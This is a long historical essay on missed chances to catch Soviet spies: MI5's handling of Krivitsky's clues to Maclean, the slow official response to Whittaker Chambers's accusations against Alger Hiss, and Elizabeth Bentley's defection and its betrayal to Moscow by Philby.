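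Suppose instead that they weight each clue. Every official starts with a score of 1. For each clue, they estimate the chance that it is true of the spy and the share of all 42 officials who fit it. If a man fits the clue, they multiply his score by the first figure divided by the second. If he does not, they multiply it by the chance that the clue is wrong divided by the share of officials who do not fit.

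| Clue | Chance that it is true of the spy | Officials who fit | Multiplier if he fits | Multiplier if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish family | 80% | 6 of 42 | 5.6 | 0.23 |
| Access to the papers | 90% | 14 of 42 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Eton and Oxford | 50% | 14 of 42 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Communist as a student | 70% | 3 of 42 | 9.8 | 0.32 |

The clue about education gets only 50 per cent because it came from a foreigner repeating what others had told him about English schools. On the first three clues, B scores 5.6 × 2.7 × 1.5, or about 22.7, and A scores 5.6 × 2.7 × 0.75, or about 11.3. B still comes first, but A stays near the top of the list. The investigators then ask about both men's student politics and learn that only A was a communist, which raises his score to about 111 and lowers B's to about 7.

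Hindsight makes it easy to give the education clue a low figure, because it is now known to be wrong. Even if the investigators had put it at 90 per cent, A would still have finished ahead of B, by about 22 to 13, provided that they had looked into A's politics. The method also assumes that the clues are independent, and family and schooling clearly were not. MI5 did not need this arithmetic to keep a man on the list when he failed one doubtful test.

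A real official, the diplomat Colville Barclay, seems to have been in B's position. He was artistic, came from an aristocratic Scottish family, and had been educated at Eton and Oxford. He was also Vansittart's stepson, which may be why Krivitsky's interrogators asked about stepsons. Peter Day wrote in 2014 that Archer and her colleague Guy Liddell had suspected Barclay at the time of the debriefing. Day gives no precise source, but his account gets some support from Liddell's diary for January 1945, in which Archer recognises a man as a possible match for Krivitsky's agent. The censor removed the man's name, but Nigel West's edition of the diaries gives it as Barclay. Nothing suggests that Barclay was a spy, and he told Day in 2003 that nobody had ever questioned him.

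### What MI5 did with the report

Archer finished her report in March 1940. By then, coldspur writes, MI5 was already easing her out of its work on communism, and her subordinate Roger Hollis took over. That year Churchill's government also dismissed MI5's director, Vernon Kell, and MI5 had to advise on thousands of internments while the country feared invasion. Officers at MI5 and SIS exchanged occasional letters about Krivitsky, who had gone to Canada, and tried to contact him there, but they apparently made no effort to find the "Imperial Council" source.

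In November MI5 dismissed Archer for denouncing the incompetence of Harker, who had succeeded Kell. Liddell thought she had "unfortunately gone too far" but blamed Harker, who had encouraged her frankness for years and whose failings had caused the quarrel. Her dismissal removed the officer who knew best which of Krivitsky's statements were firm and which were guesses, but it cannot explain why nobody followed up the report between March and November.

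Later inquiries focused mostly on Pieck. After Krivitsky's death, an MI5 officer traced an architect who had once visited Pieck in Paris and interviewed him in April 1941, without result. Germany invaded the Soviet Union two months later. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies, and Britain had less reason to look for Soviet spies. In September 1946 Michael Serpell of MI5 argued that Pieck might have run the "Imperial Council" source as well as King. But Pieck had stopped working regularly in London early in 1936, just as Maclean was starting to deliver papers. Serpell's colleague John Marriott thought the theory was weak and recommended dropping the investigation. When MI5 finally questioned Pieck in 1950, he denied having handled a second agent. Krivitsky had told him only that another man could supply the same material "at a tenth of the price".

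By now Philby could watch these efforts. The diary entry of January 1945 concerned a man who had joined Philby's section of SIS, and Philby used the occasion to ask for the old records of the King case. In 1946 Serpell also had to turn to Philby at SIS for information from the Netherlands. There is no proof that Philby steered Serpell towards Pieck, but coldspur reasonably assumes that he would have encouraged the mistake.

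### Krivitsky's death

Krivitsky returned to the United States in November 1940. On the morning of 10 February 1941 a chambermaid at the Bellevue Hotel in Washington found him dead in his room. *Assassins at Large* (Dewar, 1951) lists the facts that pointed to suicide. The door was locked and the window fastened, both from the inside, and there was no fire escape. He had been shot in the right temple with a .38 held against the skin. The gun lay near his right hand, and there were three notes in his handwriting.

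The coroner certified suicide. Krivitsky's lawyer, Louis Waldman, immediately called it murder, according to *GENERAL KRIVITSKY*, a press report from the time that mentions only two notes. Krivitsky had warned his friends never to believe that he had killed himself, and he had reason to fear Soviet agents, who had murdered Reiss in 1937 and Trotsky only six months before Krivitsky's death. Whittaker Chambers also thought it odd that Krivitsky had assured his family in one note that the Soviet government and people were their best friends. The police made it harder to settle the question by assuming suicide at once and contaminating the evidence. Blood had covered any fingerprints on the gun.

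Kern, who examined the case more closely than most, could not prove either theory. He suggested a "preemptive suicide", in which Krivitsky killed himself because he feared what Moscow would do to his family. This would explain the locked room, the handwriting and perhaps the strange note. Reiss's widow, who knew Krivitsky's handwriting, had no doubt that the notes were genuine. coldspur thinks Stalin's agents almost certainly shot him. They had a motive, but nobody has convincingly explained how they got out of the room. The physical evidence favours suicide, though it cannot show whether someone had threatened him first.

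Either way, MI5 could no longer go back to Krivitsky with a list of names, though it had had a year to do so.

### Could MI5 have found Maclean?

Klehr writes that the clues should have led the British to both Maclean and Philby. Spartacus Educational attributes a similar view about Philby to Kern, and Newton thought the small number of recruits should have made it possible to find Maclean. The numbers partly support them, since a few dozen names is a manageable list even for a service with MI5's resources. But Krivitsky's description alone might easily have put Barclay at the top of that list.

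The harshest critic is Antony Percy, who writes coldspur and wrote *Misdefending the Realm*. He accuses MI5 of "a woeful lack of resolve, leadership, and tradecraft" and of covering up its failures ever since. His work on the files is detailed and often the best guide to who wrote what and when, but the cover-up is his own interpretation, and he bases much of it on missing or contradictory records. He also calls Krivitsky's hints clear in one place and deliberately vague and misleading in another. If Krivitsky did mislead MI5 deliberately, he shares the blame. Percy makes a stronger point when he asks why nobody traced the copies of the SIS paper. Investigators did this kind of work on a different leaked document in 1949 and 1950, and it did not depend on Krivitsky's knowledge of English schools.

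Quinlan is more cautious. He leaves open whether the information was conclusive enough, and says only that the source is now widely accepted to have been one of the five Cambridge spies. Christopher Andrew, MI5's authorised historian, calls Archer's interrogation "a model of its kind" and says that neither Britain nor America had questioned a Soviet intelligence officer so professionally before. His praise seems fair, and it is compatible with much of the criticism because the failure came after the interrogation. Archer got Krivitsky to identify a specific document, which is about as much as an interrogator could hope for from a man who did not know the agent's name.

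MI5 also had a clue that did not come from Krivitsky. In December 1935 Derek Blaikie, a communist who had travelled to Moscow with Burgess, wrote to the *Daily Worker* to denounce Burgess for deserting the Party. He said Burgess was following his closest friend among the Party students at Cambridge, who had given up communism to enter the Diplomatic Service. MI5 intercepted the letter, put it in Blaikie's file and apparently forgot about it. Together with Krivitsky's account of how Moscow placed young believers in diplomatic careers, the letter was a strong reason to look at recent recruits from Cambridge.

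An officer who took "Oxford" literally would have had no reason to connect the two. Even one who did connect them would have had grounds for inquiry but not for arrest, since Blaikie named no diplomat and many students had been communists in the early 1930s. But the Foreign Office had sent King on leave on the basis of a surname and a department, and it could have questioned Maclean or given him less sensitive work while MI5 looked into his past. Identifying Maclean would have taken perhaps a few weeks of comparing staff lists, distribution lists and old files, and in the spring of 1940 nobody at MI5 had that job.

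## 1938–1948: Whittaker Chambers reports to officials for nine years

On the evening of 2 September 1939, Levine took Whittaker Chambers to see Adolf Berle, an Assistant Secretary of State, and Chambers named a long list of American officials. Levine told the British embassy about King the next day, and King was in prison within seven weeks. Alger Hiss, who became the most prominent of the Americans on Chambers's list, stayed in the State Department for about seven more years and rose quickly. During those years Chambers talked to officials at least six more times, but he never told any of them everything he knew.

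### The network and the break

Chambers dropped out of Columbia University, joined the Communist Party in 1925 and wrote for its newspaper, the *Daily Worker*. Around 1932 he moved into secret work for the GRU. By the mid-1930s he was a courier between Washington and New York, using the name Carl and delivering official papers to his Soviet handler, Boris Bykov.

Many of his contacts belonged to a secret Party organisation inside Roosevelt's New Deal agencies. Raymond Murphy, a State Department security official, later questioned Chambers twice about it. Murphy's memorandum of their first conversation, *Chambers, March 1945* (Murphy, 1945), traces the group to Harold Ware, an agricultural specialist who had worked on collective farms in Russia. At the Agricultural Adjustment Administration Ware found several ambitious young men with advanced political ideas, among them the lawyers Lee Pressman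 and Alger Hiss. They formed cells of no more than ten people. Each member was supposed to climb as high as possible in the government and shape legislation to suit the Party.

In *Chambers, August 1946*, his record of the second conversation, Murphy (1946) adds that the cell leaders met regularly but did not know who belonged to one another's groups. J. Peters, a Hungarian who ran the Party's underground from New York, came down to give them pep talks. The website that hosts both memoranda defends Hiss, but the memoranda are government records written before Hiss went on trial.

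Chambers lost faith in communism during Stalin's purges. The murder of Ignace Reiss frightened him, as did the disappearance in New York of Juliet Poyntz, another American who spied for the Soviets, and he ignored orders to travel to Moscow. Before he left the Soviet underground, he kept back some papers and microfilm as insurance against his employers and gave the material to a relative to hide.

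Chambers was inconsistent about when he left. He told Murphy both times that he left at the end of 1937, but later testified that it was "February or March 1938", according to a transcript quoted by Reuben (2002). Time's *The Case of Alger Hiss* gives April 1938. The date mattered because he later produced State Department papers that he said Hiss had given him early in 1938.

He then hid with his family for about a year. According to the Otago Daily Times' *PRE-WAR SPY RING* (1948), he said in August 1948 that he had slept by day and kept watch at night with a gun within reach. He told Murphy that Grace Hutchins had telephoned his mother and threatened his life if he did not return to the Party by the following Thursday. In April 1939 *Time* magazine hired him, and he began to live under his own name again.

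### Dinner with Berle

Levine already knew Chambers when the German-Soviet pact of 23 August made the matter urgent. Chambers was afraid that the whole Communist underground in America might now work for the Gestapo, according to American Heritage. Levine describes their conversation in his 1973 memoir. *FDR Winked at Soviet Espionage*, a polemical blog post by dcdave that is useful mainly for its quotations, quotes the memoir at length. When Levine told him that he had a duty to go to Washington, Chambers replied that the statute of limitations had not run out and that he could face fifteen to twenty years in prison. He had a wife, two children and no savings. He wanted immunity from prosecution and would accept a promise of it only from President Roosevelt.

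Levine went to the White House on about 30 August and asked Marvin McIntyre, the president's secretary, for a private audience with Roosevelt. McIntyre said this was virtually impossible at such short notice and sent him to Berle, who handled security matters for the president. Levine told Berle that his informant must not end up in the hands of the Justice Department, and Berle told him not to worry. Chambers decided that Berle's word was as good as Roosevelt's, though as far as the record shows, he never received a formal promise from anyone.

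Germany had invaded Poland by the Saturday of the dinner, and Berle came home late and tired from the State Department. After the meal his wife left him to talk with Levine and Chambers, whom Levine had introduced only as Carl, in the study and on the lawn. They went back inside at about midnight, and Berle took notes in pencil while Chambers went over the main points again. Chambers says in his memoir, *Witness*, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Adolf Berle*, that this was after a good many drinks. He assumed that the notes were an outline for further conversations and an investigation. He also remembered Berle saying that the country could not go into the war "without clean services".

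### What the notes contain

Berle headed his four pages "Underground Espionage Agent". Levine took this to be a disguised reference to Chambers, whose name Berle had agreed not to write down. Levine counted about forty names in the pages, including his own. The historian Kathryn Olmsted says Chambers named eighteen current and former government employees that evening, some only as sympathisers.

Berle listed three former government lawyers, Lee Pressman, Nathan Witt and John Abt, as members of an "underground group". He described Donald Hiss, Alger's younger brother, as a member of the Communist Party with Pressman and Witt. Time quotes Berle's entry for Alger Hiss, which lists him as assistant to Sayre, another Assistant Secretary of State, followed by "C.P.—1937" and "Member of Underground Com.—Active".

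These entries contain no accusation that either brother handed over a document, but others clearly concern espionage. One reads "Plans for two super-battleships secured in 1937—who gave—". In another, Berle placed Vincent Reno at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, an army weapons testing site, as the assistant to a particular colonel. Berle also noted that a Communist was working on the secret bombsight, and took down an address to which the Soviet networks sent cables. An attentive reader would have concluded that a Soviet service was stealing military secrets and that the Hiss brothers belonged to the organisation from which it drew some of its people, though the notes contain no direct statement that the Hisses were spies.

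Levine remembered a stronger accusation. According to his memoir, Chambers said that six State Department officials, including both Hisses, had knowingly supplied confidential information to Soviet agents. Levine also wrote that Chambers accused Harry Dexter White of the Treasury, and that Berle exclaimed that he knew White well and could not believe it. Chambers said he had deliberately left White out because he hoped he had persuaded him to break with the Party. White's name is not in Berle's notes, but it is in the list Levine wrote at his hotel that night. The historian Bruce Craig suggests that Chambers mentioned White to Levine before or after dinner but not to Berle. This fits all the written evidence and requires only that Levine misremembered Berle's remark thirty-four years later.

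Berle himself later played down the notes, testifying in 1948 that Chambers had described an effort to cultivate sympathisers, with no question of espionage. In his diary entry about the evening, however, he wrote that Levine had opened up "another idea of the Russian espionage". Berle was working for President Truman's election in 1948, and he wrote to a friend that he hoped his testimony had been "sedative".

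Berle gave a fuller explanation two years later to Chester Lane, a lawyer for Hiss. In *The Berle Memorandum*, Lane (1950) recorded Berle's view that the notes were reasonably accurate but that Chambers had backed down under questioning. By the end, Berle said, Chambers was describing the Hisses and others only as people the Party had tried to interest in its point of view. Chambers had seemed sincere to Berle but "gave the appearance of a crackpot". The website's essay *Hiss and Chambers* adopts this version.

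Berle's explanation holds only if he took the notes while Chambers was talking, before the retreat. Chambers and Levine both wrote that he took them at the end, as a summary. If they were right, he wrote "Active" beside Hiss's name after he had finished asking questions. Neither Chambers nor Levine was neutral, but Berle's diary, which he wrote within days, supports them on the subject of the conversation.

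### Berle and the president

Berle wrote in his diary that it had become "necessary to take a few simple measures", but it is unclear what these were. Less than ten weeks earlier, on 26 June, Roosevelt had sent the Secretary of State an order directing espionage information to the FBI. Berle did not give the FBI the notes or tell it what Chambers had said. He explained in 1948 that Chambers had not wanted the FBI to have the information, particularly if it learned he was the source, and had indicated that he would not back up the story.

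Levine is the main witness for the claim that Berle went to Roosevelt. He wrote that when he called on Berle a couple of weeks later, Berle indicated that the president had rebuffed him. As best Levine could recall, Roosevelt had said something like "Oh, forget it, Adolf". Two acquaintances of Berle told Levine that the president had told Berle to go jump in a lake, but Levine did not remember hearing this from Berle himself. Later writers have made the reply ruder, and the polemicist Ann Coulter turned it into an obscenity. Berle denied the account and said that nobody went to the president with reports as unsubstantial as these.

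The FBI heard a version of Levine's story long before he published his memoir. In May 1941 Ludwig Lore, a former Communist in New York, told the bureau that a former Soviet agent had sent Roosevelt a list of Communists in the government through a trusted friend. Lore said the list had lain on the president's desk for several weeks and nothing had happened. The agent turned out to be Chambers. Lore probably got the story from Chambers or somebody close to him, so his account does not independently confirm Levine's, but it does show that Levine did not invent the story in old age.

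Levine says he spent the following winter trying other routes to the White House. He told William Bullitt, the ambassador to France, and the union leader David Dubinsky, and both reported that Roosevelt had dismissed their warnings. He also gave the broadcaster Walter Winchell an outline without names. Winchell wrote in his memoirs that he had alerted the president, so Roosevelt very probably heard from somebody that Soviet agents were working in the State Department. The claim that anyone gave Roosevelt Hiss's name in 1939 depends on Levine's word.

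According to Levine, the French premier had already told Bullitt earlier in 1939 that French counter-intelligence was on the trail of two State Department officials, brothers named Hiss, and Bullitt had laughed it off. The French report would have been valuable corroboration of Chambers's if anyone had connected the two. But the story reached print through Levine, and it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

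### The FBI finds Chambers

The best source for what the FBI did is a memorandum of 29 December 1948 by D. M. Ladd, a senior official, which Benson and Warner reprint. By then the case was widely reported, and J. Edgar Hoover wanted to know why his bureau had taken so long. Ladd had an interest in protecting the FBI, but he was fairly candid, giving dates and file numbers and listing four "delinquencies".

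On 28 February 1941, eighteen days after Krivitsky's death, Berle asked the FBI to send someone to talk to him about Chambers. He seems to have wanted to know whether the FBI was interested in Chambers. An FBI official replied that the bureau was not conducting any investigation. On 10 March Berle telephoned to say he feared Russian agencies were looking for Chambers. An official filed a note of the call, and nobody followed it up.

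The FBI was already looking for Chambers without knowing who he was. In the autumn of 1940, an informant had reported that Lore knew a former high officer of the Soviet secret police, and headquarters had told the New York office to identify him. Lore refused to name the man in May 1941 but named Chambers in August. He also claimed that a go-between had asked Hoover for immunity on Chambers's behalf and that Hoover had refused. Hoover did not recall this, and Lore was wrong about other things. For example, he said Chambers had served abroad for eight years, but the FBI found no trace of this service.

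On 18 August headquarters ordered a discreet inquiry into Chambers's background before anyone approached him. The inquiry took until 4 March 1942. The only explanation Ladd could suggest for the delay was that field offices had fallen behind with all their work around the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Two FBI agents interviewed Chambers on 13 May 1942, two years and eight months after the dinner. He told them that he had already given everything to Berle, and telephoned Berle in front of them to ask whether he might repeat it. The FBI had not known about the 1939 conversation until then. Chambers denied any direct connection with the OGPU, an older name for the Soviet secret police, and said that he had been a "morale officer" who kept recruits in line with Party policy. The denial was true in a narrow sense, because he had worked for Soviet military intelligence. The agents were looking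 for the secret policeman Lore had described, and apparently did not ask about military intelligence.

The FBI acted on the interview. Ladd found that it had already been investigating twenty-one of the people Chambers named and that it opened cases on five more. In December 1942 the New York office identified "Peter," whom Chambers had described as his superior, as J. Peters. Chambers confirmed this from a photograph in March 1943, but he was ill with heart trouble and the agents had only five minutes with him.

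According to ABA Journal's *The Pumpkin Papers Incriminate Alger Hiss*, Chambers had made his accusation against Hiss to the FBI by 1942. Yet the bureau didn't get Berle's notes until June 1943, thirteen months after the interview. Ladd thought the notes "very sketchy and disjointed" and conceded that somebody should have asked Berle at the time what they meant. The agents had seen no hurry because they assumed Chambers had told them the same things he had told Berle. But Chambers had told Berle about stolen battleship plans, while he had told the agents that he was a morale officer.

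### How the account changed

Chambers volunteered information only once. *Poland 1939, Spain 1936, Washington 1948* (2014), an article on a website devoted to him, says that after his disappointment with Berle he waited for officials to come to him and answered them "less and less openly". The surviving records of his interviews support this account on espionage.

| Date | Official | On espionage | On Alger Hiss |
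|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Berle | Soviet agents had obtained battleship plans, and a Communist worked on the bombsight | Communist, active in the underground |
| May 1942 | FBI | He had no direct connection with the secret police | Accused again |
| March 1945 | Murphy | Members disclosed "much confidential matter" | Third in importance among the leaders |
| August 1946 | Murphy | The group was "not a spy ring" and exchanged no secret documents | A leader whose job was "to mess up policy" |

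Chambers gave by far the most information about the organisation in his first interview with Murphy, on 20 March 1945. He ranked its leaders and said that he spoke from personal knowledge. He described White as a rather timid Party member who had brought other Communists into the Treasury. He also said that two State Department officials, Noel Field and Laurence Duggan, had told a Soviet agent whatever she wanted to know. He was in effect accusing them of espionage, and he had not handled either man himself.

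FBI agents questioned Chambers again in May and July. Benson and Warner say he told his story in detail in May, but Craig (2001) describes him as "relatively closed-mouthed" in both interviews and thinks he added little to what Berle had heard. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, since he could describe the Party underground in detail and still leave out the stolen papers.

By August 1946 Chambers's account differed even more from the one he later gave. He now said that Hiss's group had passed him only sealed reports on its membership and policy. He called the group more important and cunning than a spy ring because its members influenced their departments' decisions. He may well have believed this, but he knew that he had carried stolen documents and still had some.

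Some smaller details also changed. In Murphy's first memorandum, Hiss refuses to leave the Party in early 1935, when Chambers was still a member. In the second, he refuses in early 1938, "with tears in his eyes". The first date may be Murphy's mistake. Chambers also named two different men as Ware's successor. Such changes are common when people recall events from ten years earlier, and they do not discredit the outline of his account, but a defence lawyer would have used them all.

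### Hiss's career in the meantime

When Chambers went to see Berle, Hiss was thirty-four. He had studied under Felix Frankfurter at Harvard and clerked for Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, but in the State Department he was still only an assistant to Sayre, so moving him to less sensitive work would have caused little fuss.

In 1941 Berle asked two people about the Hiss brothers: Frankfurter, by then on the Supreme Court, and Dean Acheson, an Assistant Secretary of State and a friend of the family. Berle said that both men endorsed the brothers without reservation, but Acheson later said that he had vouched only for Donald, who worked for him. Both men liked the Hisses and had no means of knowing about secret Party meetings. Truman Library's *Weinstein, Allen Papers*, a catalogue of a historian's research files, also lists an FBI file on Hiss that begins in 1941 under the Hatch Act, which restricted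 federal employees' political activities.

Hiss kept rising. In 1944 he was executive secretary of the Dumbarton Oaks conference, where the Allies drew up plans for the United Nations. In February 1945 he went to Yalta as a technical adviser and was present while Roosevelt negotiated with Stalin. Chambers told Murphy the following month that Hiss had been the third most important leader of a Communist underground. Five weeks later, the conference that founded the United Nations opened in San Francisco with Hiss as its secretary general.

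James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, was the first senior official known to have asked Hiss about the rumours. In 1946 Byrnes heard that congressmen were about to denounce Hiss in the House. Hiss told him that he was not a Communist, and Byrnes advised him to go to the FBI, which gave him what Time calls a "cursory interview". Later that year the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace elected Hiss its president at $20,000 a year. Its chairman, John Foster Dulles, also asked him about the rumours and accepted his answer. A few months after Hiss took up the post, FBI agents asked him whether he had ever heard of Whittaker Chambers, and he said that he had not.

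Hiss left the State Department around the end of 1946, about seven years and three months after the dinner with Berle and about four and a half years after the FBI first interviewed Chambers. He left for a better job and was not dismissed, though the rumours may have made him more willing to go.

Chambers could not say whether Hiss was still helping the Soviet Union in 1944 or 1945, because he had left the network in 1938. If Hiss was still helping, the delay in acting on Chambers's warning had allowed him to gain more access as he rose from junior official to one who travelled with the president.

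### Indifferent officials or a bad witness?

In August 1948 Chambers complained that he had told Berle about a Communist spy ring and that officials had done nothing. Plenty of evidence supports him. Berle waited about eighteen months before he spoke to the FBI and then did not tell it what he knew. The FBI filed a warning about a threat to a witness's life without acting on it, and it took nine months to interview Chambers once it had his name.

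But Chambers was also a difficult witness. He gave Berle no proof, though he had documents in storage that would have supplied it, and he told the FBI that he had been a sort of Party chaplain. From the 1942 and 1946 interviews alone, an official could have made a case only for secret Party membership, which was embarrassing for a diplomat but was not espionage. Fear of prosecution explains much of his reticence in 1939. It is a less convincing explanation by 1946, since the statute of limitations that protected Hiss from an espionage charge in 1948 would presumably have protected Chambers for the same acts. By 1946 he had a senior job at *Time* to lose and had already given the FBI a misleading account. He was also reluctant to ruin people who had been his friends.

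His silence would have made a prosecution almost impossible, but it does not explain why nobody made inquiries, because several of his 1939 leads could be checked without relying on his word. The army could have found out in a day whether Reno worked for the colonel at Aberdeen, and then looked into Reno's past. The FBI could have asked the telegraph companies about the cable address and put the names to Krivitsky, who was in the United States for much of the next seventeen months. Any of these steps might have corroborated Chambers's account without a second conversation with him.

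The British sent King home on less evidence than Berle had. Levine was only repeating what Krivitsky had told him, whereas Chambers said he had worked with the people he accused. But the embassy passed on Levine's tip at once, while Berle kept his information from the people who could have investigated it. The Hisses, unlike King, had influential friends, and when Berle did check on them, their reputation outweighed the word of Chambers, who seemed unbalanced.

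Roosevelt's attitude, if Levine reported it correctly, would help explain why Berle did so little before 1941. It cannot account for the FBI's delays, since Ladd found no White House order to leave Chambers alone. After June 1941, the alliance with the Soviet Union made the subject unwelcome, and the FBI's wartime workload grew.

In the spring of 1948 Thomas Donegan, a special assistant to the Attorney General, presented an FBI report on Hiss to a federal grand jury in New York. Hiss appeared and again denied knowing Chambers. The jury had reached no conclusion by the summer, when the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), which had a Republican majority, began its own hearings. According to Craig, the committee's staff had Murphy's memorandum of March 1945. Chambers, now a senior editor at *Time*, received the committee's subpoena at the beginning of August, when his documents were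 still hidden.

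## 1945–1948: Elizabeth Bentley's confession and the leak to Moscow

HUAC sent for Chambers because Elizabeth Bentley's testimony on 31 July 1948 had reminded its chief investigator of him. Bentley told the committee that she had carried secrets from officials in Washington to Soviet intelligence. She had told the FBI the same story in November 1945, less than a year after leaving the network, so her information was much more recent than Chambers's. The FBI believed her and assigned about 250 agents to the case, but the investigation never led to an espionage charge, partly because Moscow heard of her confession within two weeks.

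### From courier to manager

Bentley came from Connecticut, studied at Vassar and Columbia, and joined the Communist Party in 1935. She later worked at the Italian Library of Information, a Fascist propaganda office in New York, and offered the Party what she learned there. In 1938 the Party put her in touch with Jacob Golos, who became her superior and her lover. According to an October 1946 FBI memorandum reprinted by the CIA, she became a regular courier in the summer of 1941. She went to Washington about every two weeks to see Nathan Gregory Silvermaster, a government economist whose group photographed official documents in his basement, and brought back an average of forty rolls of undeveloped film.

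The FBI had nearly caught her at the start. Agents watching Golos saw him meet her outside her office and followed her until 20 August 1941, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Elizabeth Bentley*. They stopped just as she was starting the Washington trips.

Golos died of a heart attack in November 1943, and Bentley took over his agents. The best source for what followed is *White Notebook No.2* (Vassiliev, 2007), which contains notes Vassiliev made in the 1990s from the KGB's file on her. The notes are his extracts and summaries, but they agree with American records on many small points.

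Her new handler, the illegal Iskhak Akhmerov, wanted to deal with Silvermaster directly. Bentley kept finding reasons why this was impossible: Silvermaster worked every day, had guests on Sundays and could not explain another trip to New York. In April 1944 she told Akhmerov that she worked for Earl Browder, the leader of the American Communist Party, and not for the Soviet service. That spring Browder also gave her a second group of officials, which the FBI later named after one member, Victor Perlo of the War Production Board.

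Bentley managed her agents carelessly. Some had her home telephone number, she sometimes met them in her apartment, and she claimed that a good agent could sense surveillance by instinct. A colleague secretly followed her to a meeting with Perlo without her noticing. In December 1944, the colleague reported that the agents all knew one another and that even a cursory investigation would expose the whole group. By then Browder had given in, and Moscow was taking away her agents one by one.

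### Why she went to the FBI

The Soviet service tried to console her. It awarded her the Order of the Red Star and offered her $200 a month, which she declined after a night's thought. Her handlers also wrote to Moscow several times about finding her a husband. They wanted her to leave the United States Service and Shipping Corporation, the parcel company she helped run, although it was almost the only thing she had left. In the spring of 1945 she began an affair with Peter Heller, whom she and her handlers came to suspect of working for American counter-intelligence.

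In August she visited the FBI office in New Haven, apparently to find out how the bureau might treat her, but she did not tell her story. Golen's *Elizabeth Bentley* says she named dozens of people that month. This must be too early, because Hoover sent the White House the first names she gave on 8 November, and the FBI dated her accusations to November.

In late September Bentley threatened the Russians. She arrived half-drunk at a meeting with Anatoly Gorsky, the senior Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, who served at the embassy under the name Gromov. She called the Russians gangsters, said her testimony would interest HUAC, and mentioned that Heller had indirectly offered to recruit her for the FBI. Gorsky concluded that she had not yet betrayed anyone, but that the only remaining option was to get rid of her.

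Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of Soviet state security, disagreed. On 11 October he replied that Bentley's nerves, her personal life and perhaps her business partner explained the outburst, and that she would not defect for now. He told Gorsky to be friendly and to offer her up to $3,000. If she made more threats, Gorsky was to tell her that American agencies were unlikely to use her "exposés" in the current political situation. Gorsky met her again later that month and gave her $2,000, for which she signed a receipt.

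Merkulov's prediction held for less than four weeks. Louis Budenz, the editor of the *Daily Worker*, had just left the Communist Party, and he knew Bentley's name and what she did. She told Gorsky she was sure Budenz had already told the FBI everything. Merkulov later thought this fear caused her defection. It probably explains the timing, but she had already lost Golos, her agents and any trust in her handlers. On 7 November 1945 she went back to the FBI and began to talk.

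### The FBI's first three weeks

Hoover wrote to the White House the next day, naming fourteen people, thirteen of whom worked or had worked for the government or the armed forces. Five had served in the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency, and one, Lauchlin Currie, had been an assistant to President Roosevelt. Hoover credited "the Bureau's investigative operations" with information that a single witness had volunteered the day before. He cautioned that the FBI could not yet tell how many of these people knew where their information was going.

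The FBI had good reasons to take Bentley seriously. She had named some of the same people as Chambers, and Igor Gouzenko's defection in Ottawa two months earlier had convinced officials that Soviet espionage was extensive. The FBI gave her the codename Gregory, and the memorandum of October 1946 describes her life at length without using "he" or "she".

Bentley signed a 108-page statement on 30 November. Totals for the people she named vary, mainly because writers count different things. The FBI counted more than 150 names, whatever the person's role. One common estimate is nearly 150 people implicated in espionage, including 37 federal employees. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives 41 Soviet sources, as many as were on a list that reached Moscow in December. That list is a poor guide to the number of moles because it includes Golos, who was dead, Budenz, who had left,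 and several journalists.

The FBI also sent Bentley back to the Russians. Benson and Warner write that for about a year it hoped to "double" her, having her pretend to keep working for Moscow while reporting to the FBI. On 21 November she met Gorsky in New York. According to his report in Vassiliev, she was very calm, talked for about an hour and agreed to meet again in January. About fifteen minutes after leaving her, he noticed a car with three people in it following him. He lost it after more than half an hour and a subway ride.

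This meeting allowed the FBI to identify the man Bentley knew only as "Al" as Gromov of the Soviet embassy, whose real name was Gorsky. The FBI was lucky, because when Gorsky returned to Washington the next day, he found that Moscow had cabled to say Bentley had betrayed them and he must not meet her.

### How Philby warned Moscow

Hoover had told William Stephenson, who represented British intelligence in New York, about Bentley's case. Stephenson informed SIS in London, where Kim Philby now ran the section responsible for counter-espionage against the Soviet Union. The KGB file attributes the resulting reports to an agent called "S", whom Coldspur's *On Philby, Gouzenko, and ELLI* takes to be Philby. That identification fits Philby's job and what "S" knew.

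The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates Philby's warning to 4 December. But Moscow sent its first orders on 22 November, so it must have heard earlier. The file in Vassiliev resolves the conflict because it contains three reports from Philby about Bentley.

| Date of cable from London | What Philby reported | What Moscow had done or did next |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Bentley had gone to the FBI, which had identified thirty agents but had given the British only two names | Told Gorsky on 22 November not to meet her, and ordered precautions on 23 November |
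| 27 November | The FBI had sent three more names | Had already begun to shut down the networks |
| 4 December | Forty-one names | Could now check how much she had revealed |

The museum's date is therefore the date of the long list. Hoover had withheld almost all the names in November, which was sensible but did not help, because Moscow needed only Bentley's name. She had written out a list of her contacts for her handlers in January, so they knew whom she could expose.

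### Moscow's orders

Gorsky's instructions of 23 November were to break off contact with thirteen agents and tell five of them why. If American investigators questioned these five, they were to deny any secret dealings with Bentley and call her statements lies and a provocation. They were not to deny knowing her, because the FBI might have watched their meetings. They also had to drop their own sources without giving the real reason. Everyone was to destroy government papers kept at home, and agents who received money would get three or four months' pay in advance. Gorsky also arranged passwords so that the service could resume contact later.

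The New York station received similar orders, and Moscow recalled Akhmerov. Merkulov reported the betrayal to Stalin on 24 November. Two days later he recalled Gorsky as well, and told him that his priority was to protect "Homer" and that he should stop meeting him. Homer was Donald Maclean, whom MI5 had failed to find in 1940 and who was by then at the British embassy in Washington. If Moscow had not heard about Bentley, the FBI agents who had begun following Gorsky might have seen him with Maclean. Philby's leak may therefore have protected a more valuable agent than any of Bentley's.

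On 27 November Gorsky suggested killing Bentley. He considered putting a slow poison on a pillow or in a powder compact. He rejected shooting her as too noisy and pushing her under a train as unreliable. A staged suicide was also risky because she was tall and strong. Merkulov refused the same day, with the agreement of his superior, Lavrenty Beria. The service revived the idea in 1947 but never carried it out.

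Moscow would probably have discovered Bentley's betrayal soon even without Philby, so the FBI's failure can't be blamed on him alone. Gorsky had seen the car on 21 November, before he knew about Philby's message, and was sure that Bentley had brought it with her. In early December another Soviet agent recognised an FBI car outside the home of Helen Tenney, one of Bentley's OSS contacts, and then at a meeting place that the network had never used before. Philby gave Moscow a reliable account of what the FBI knew and a head start of perhaps a few days or weeks, which was enough time to burn papers and agree on a story.

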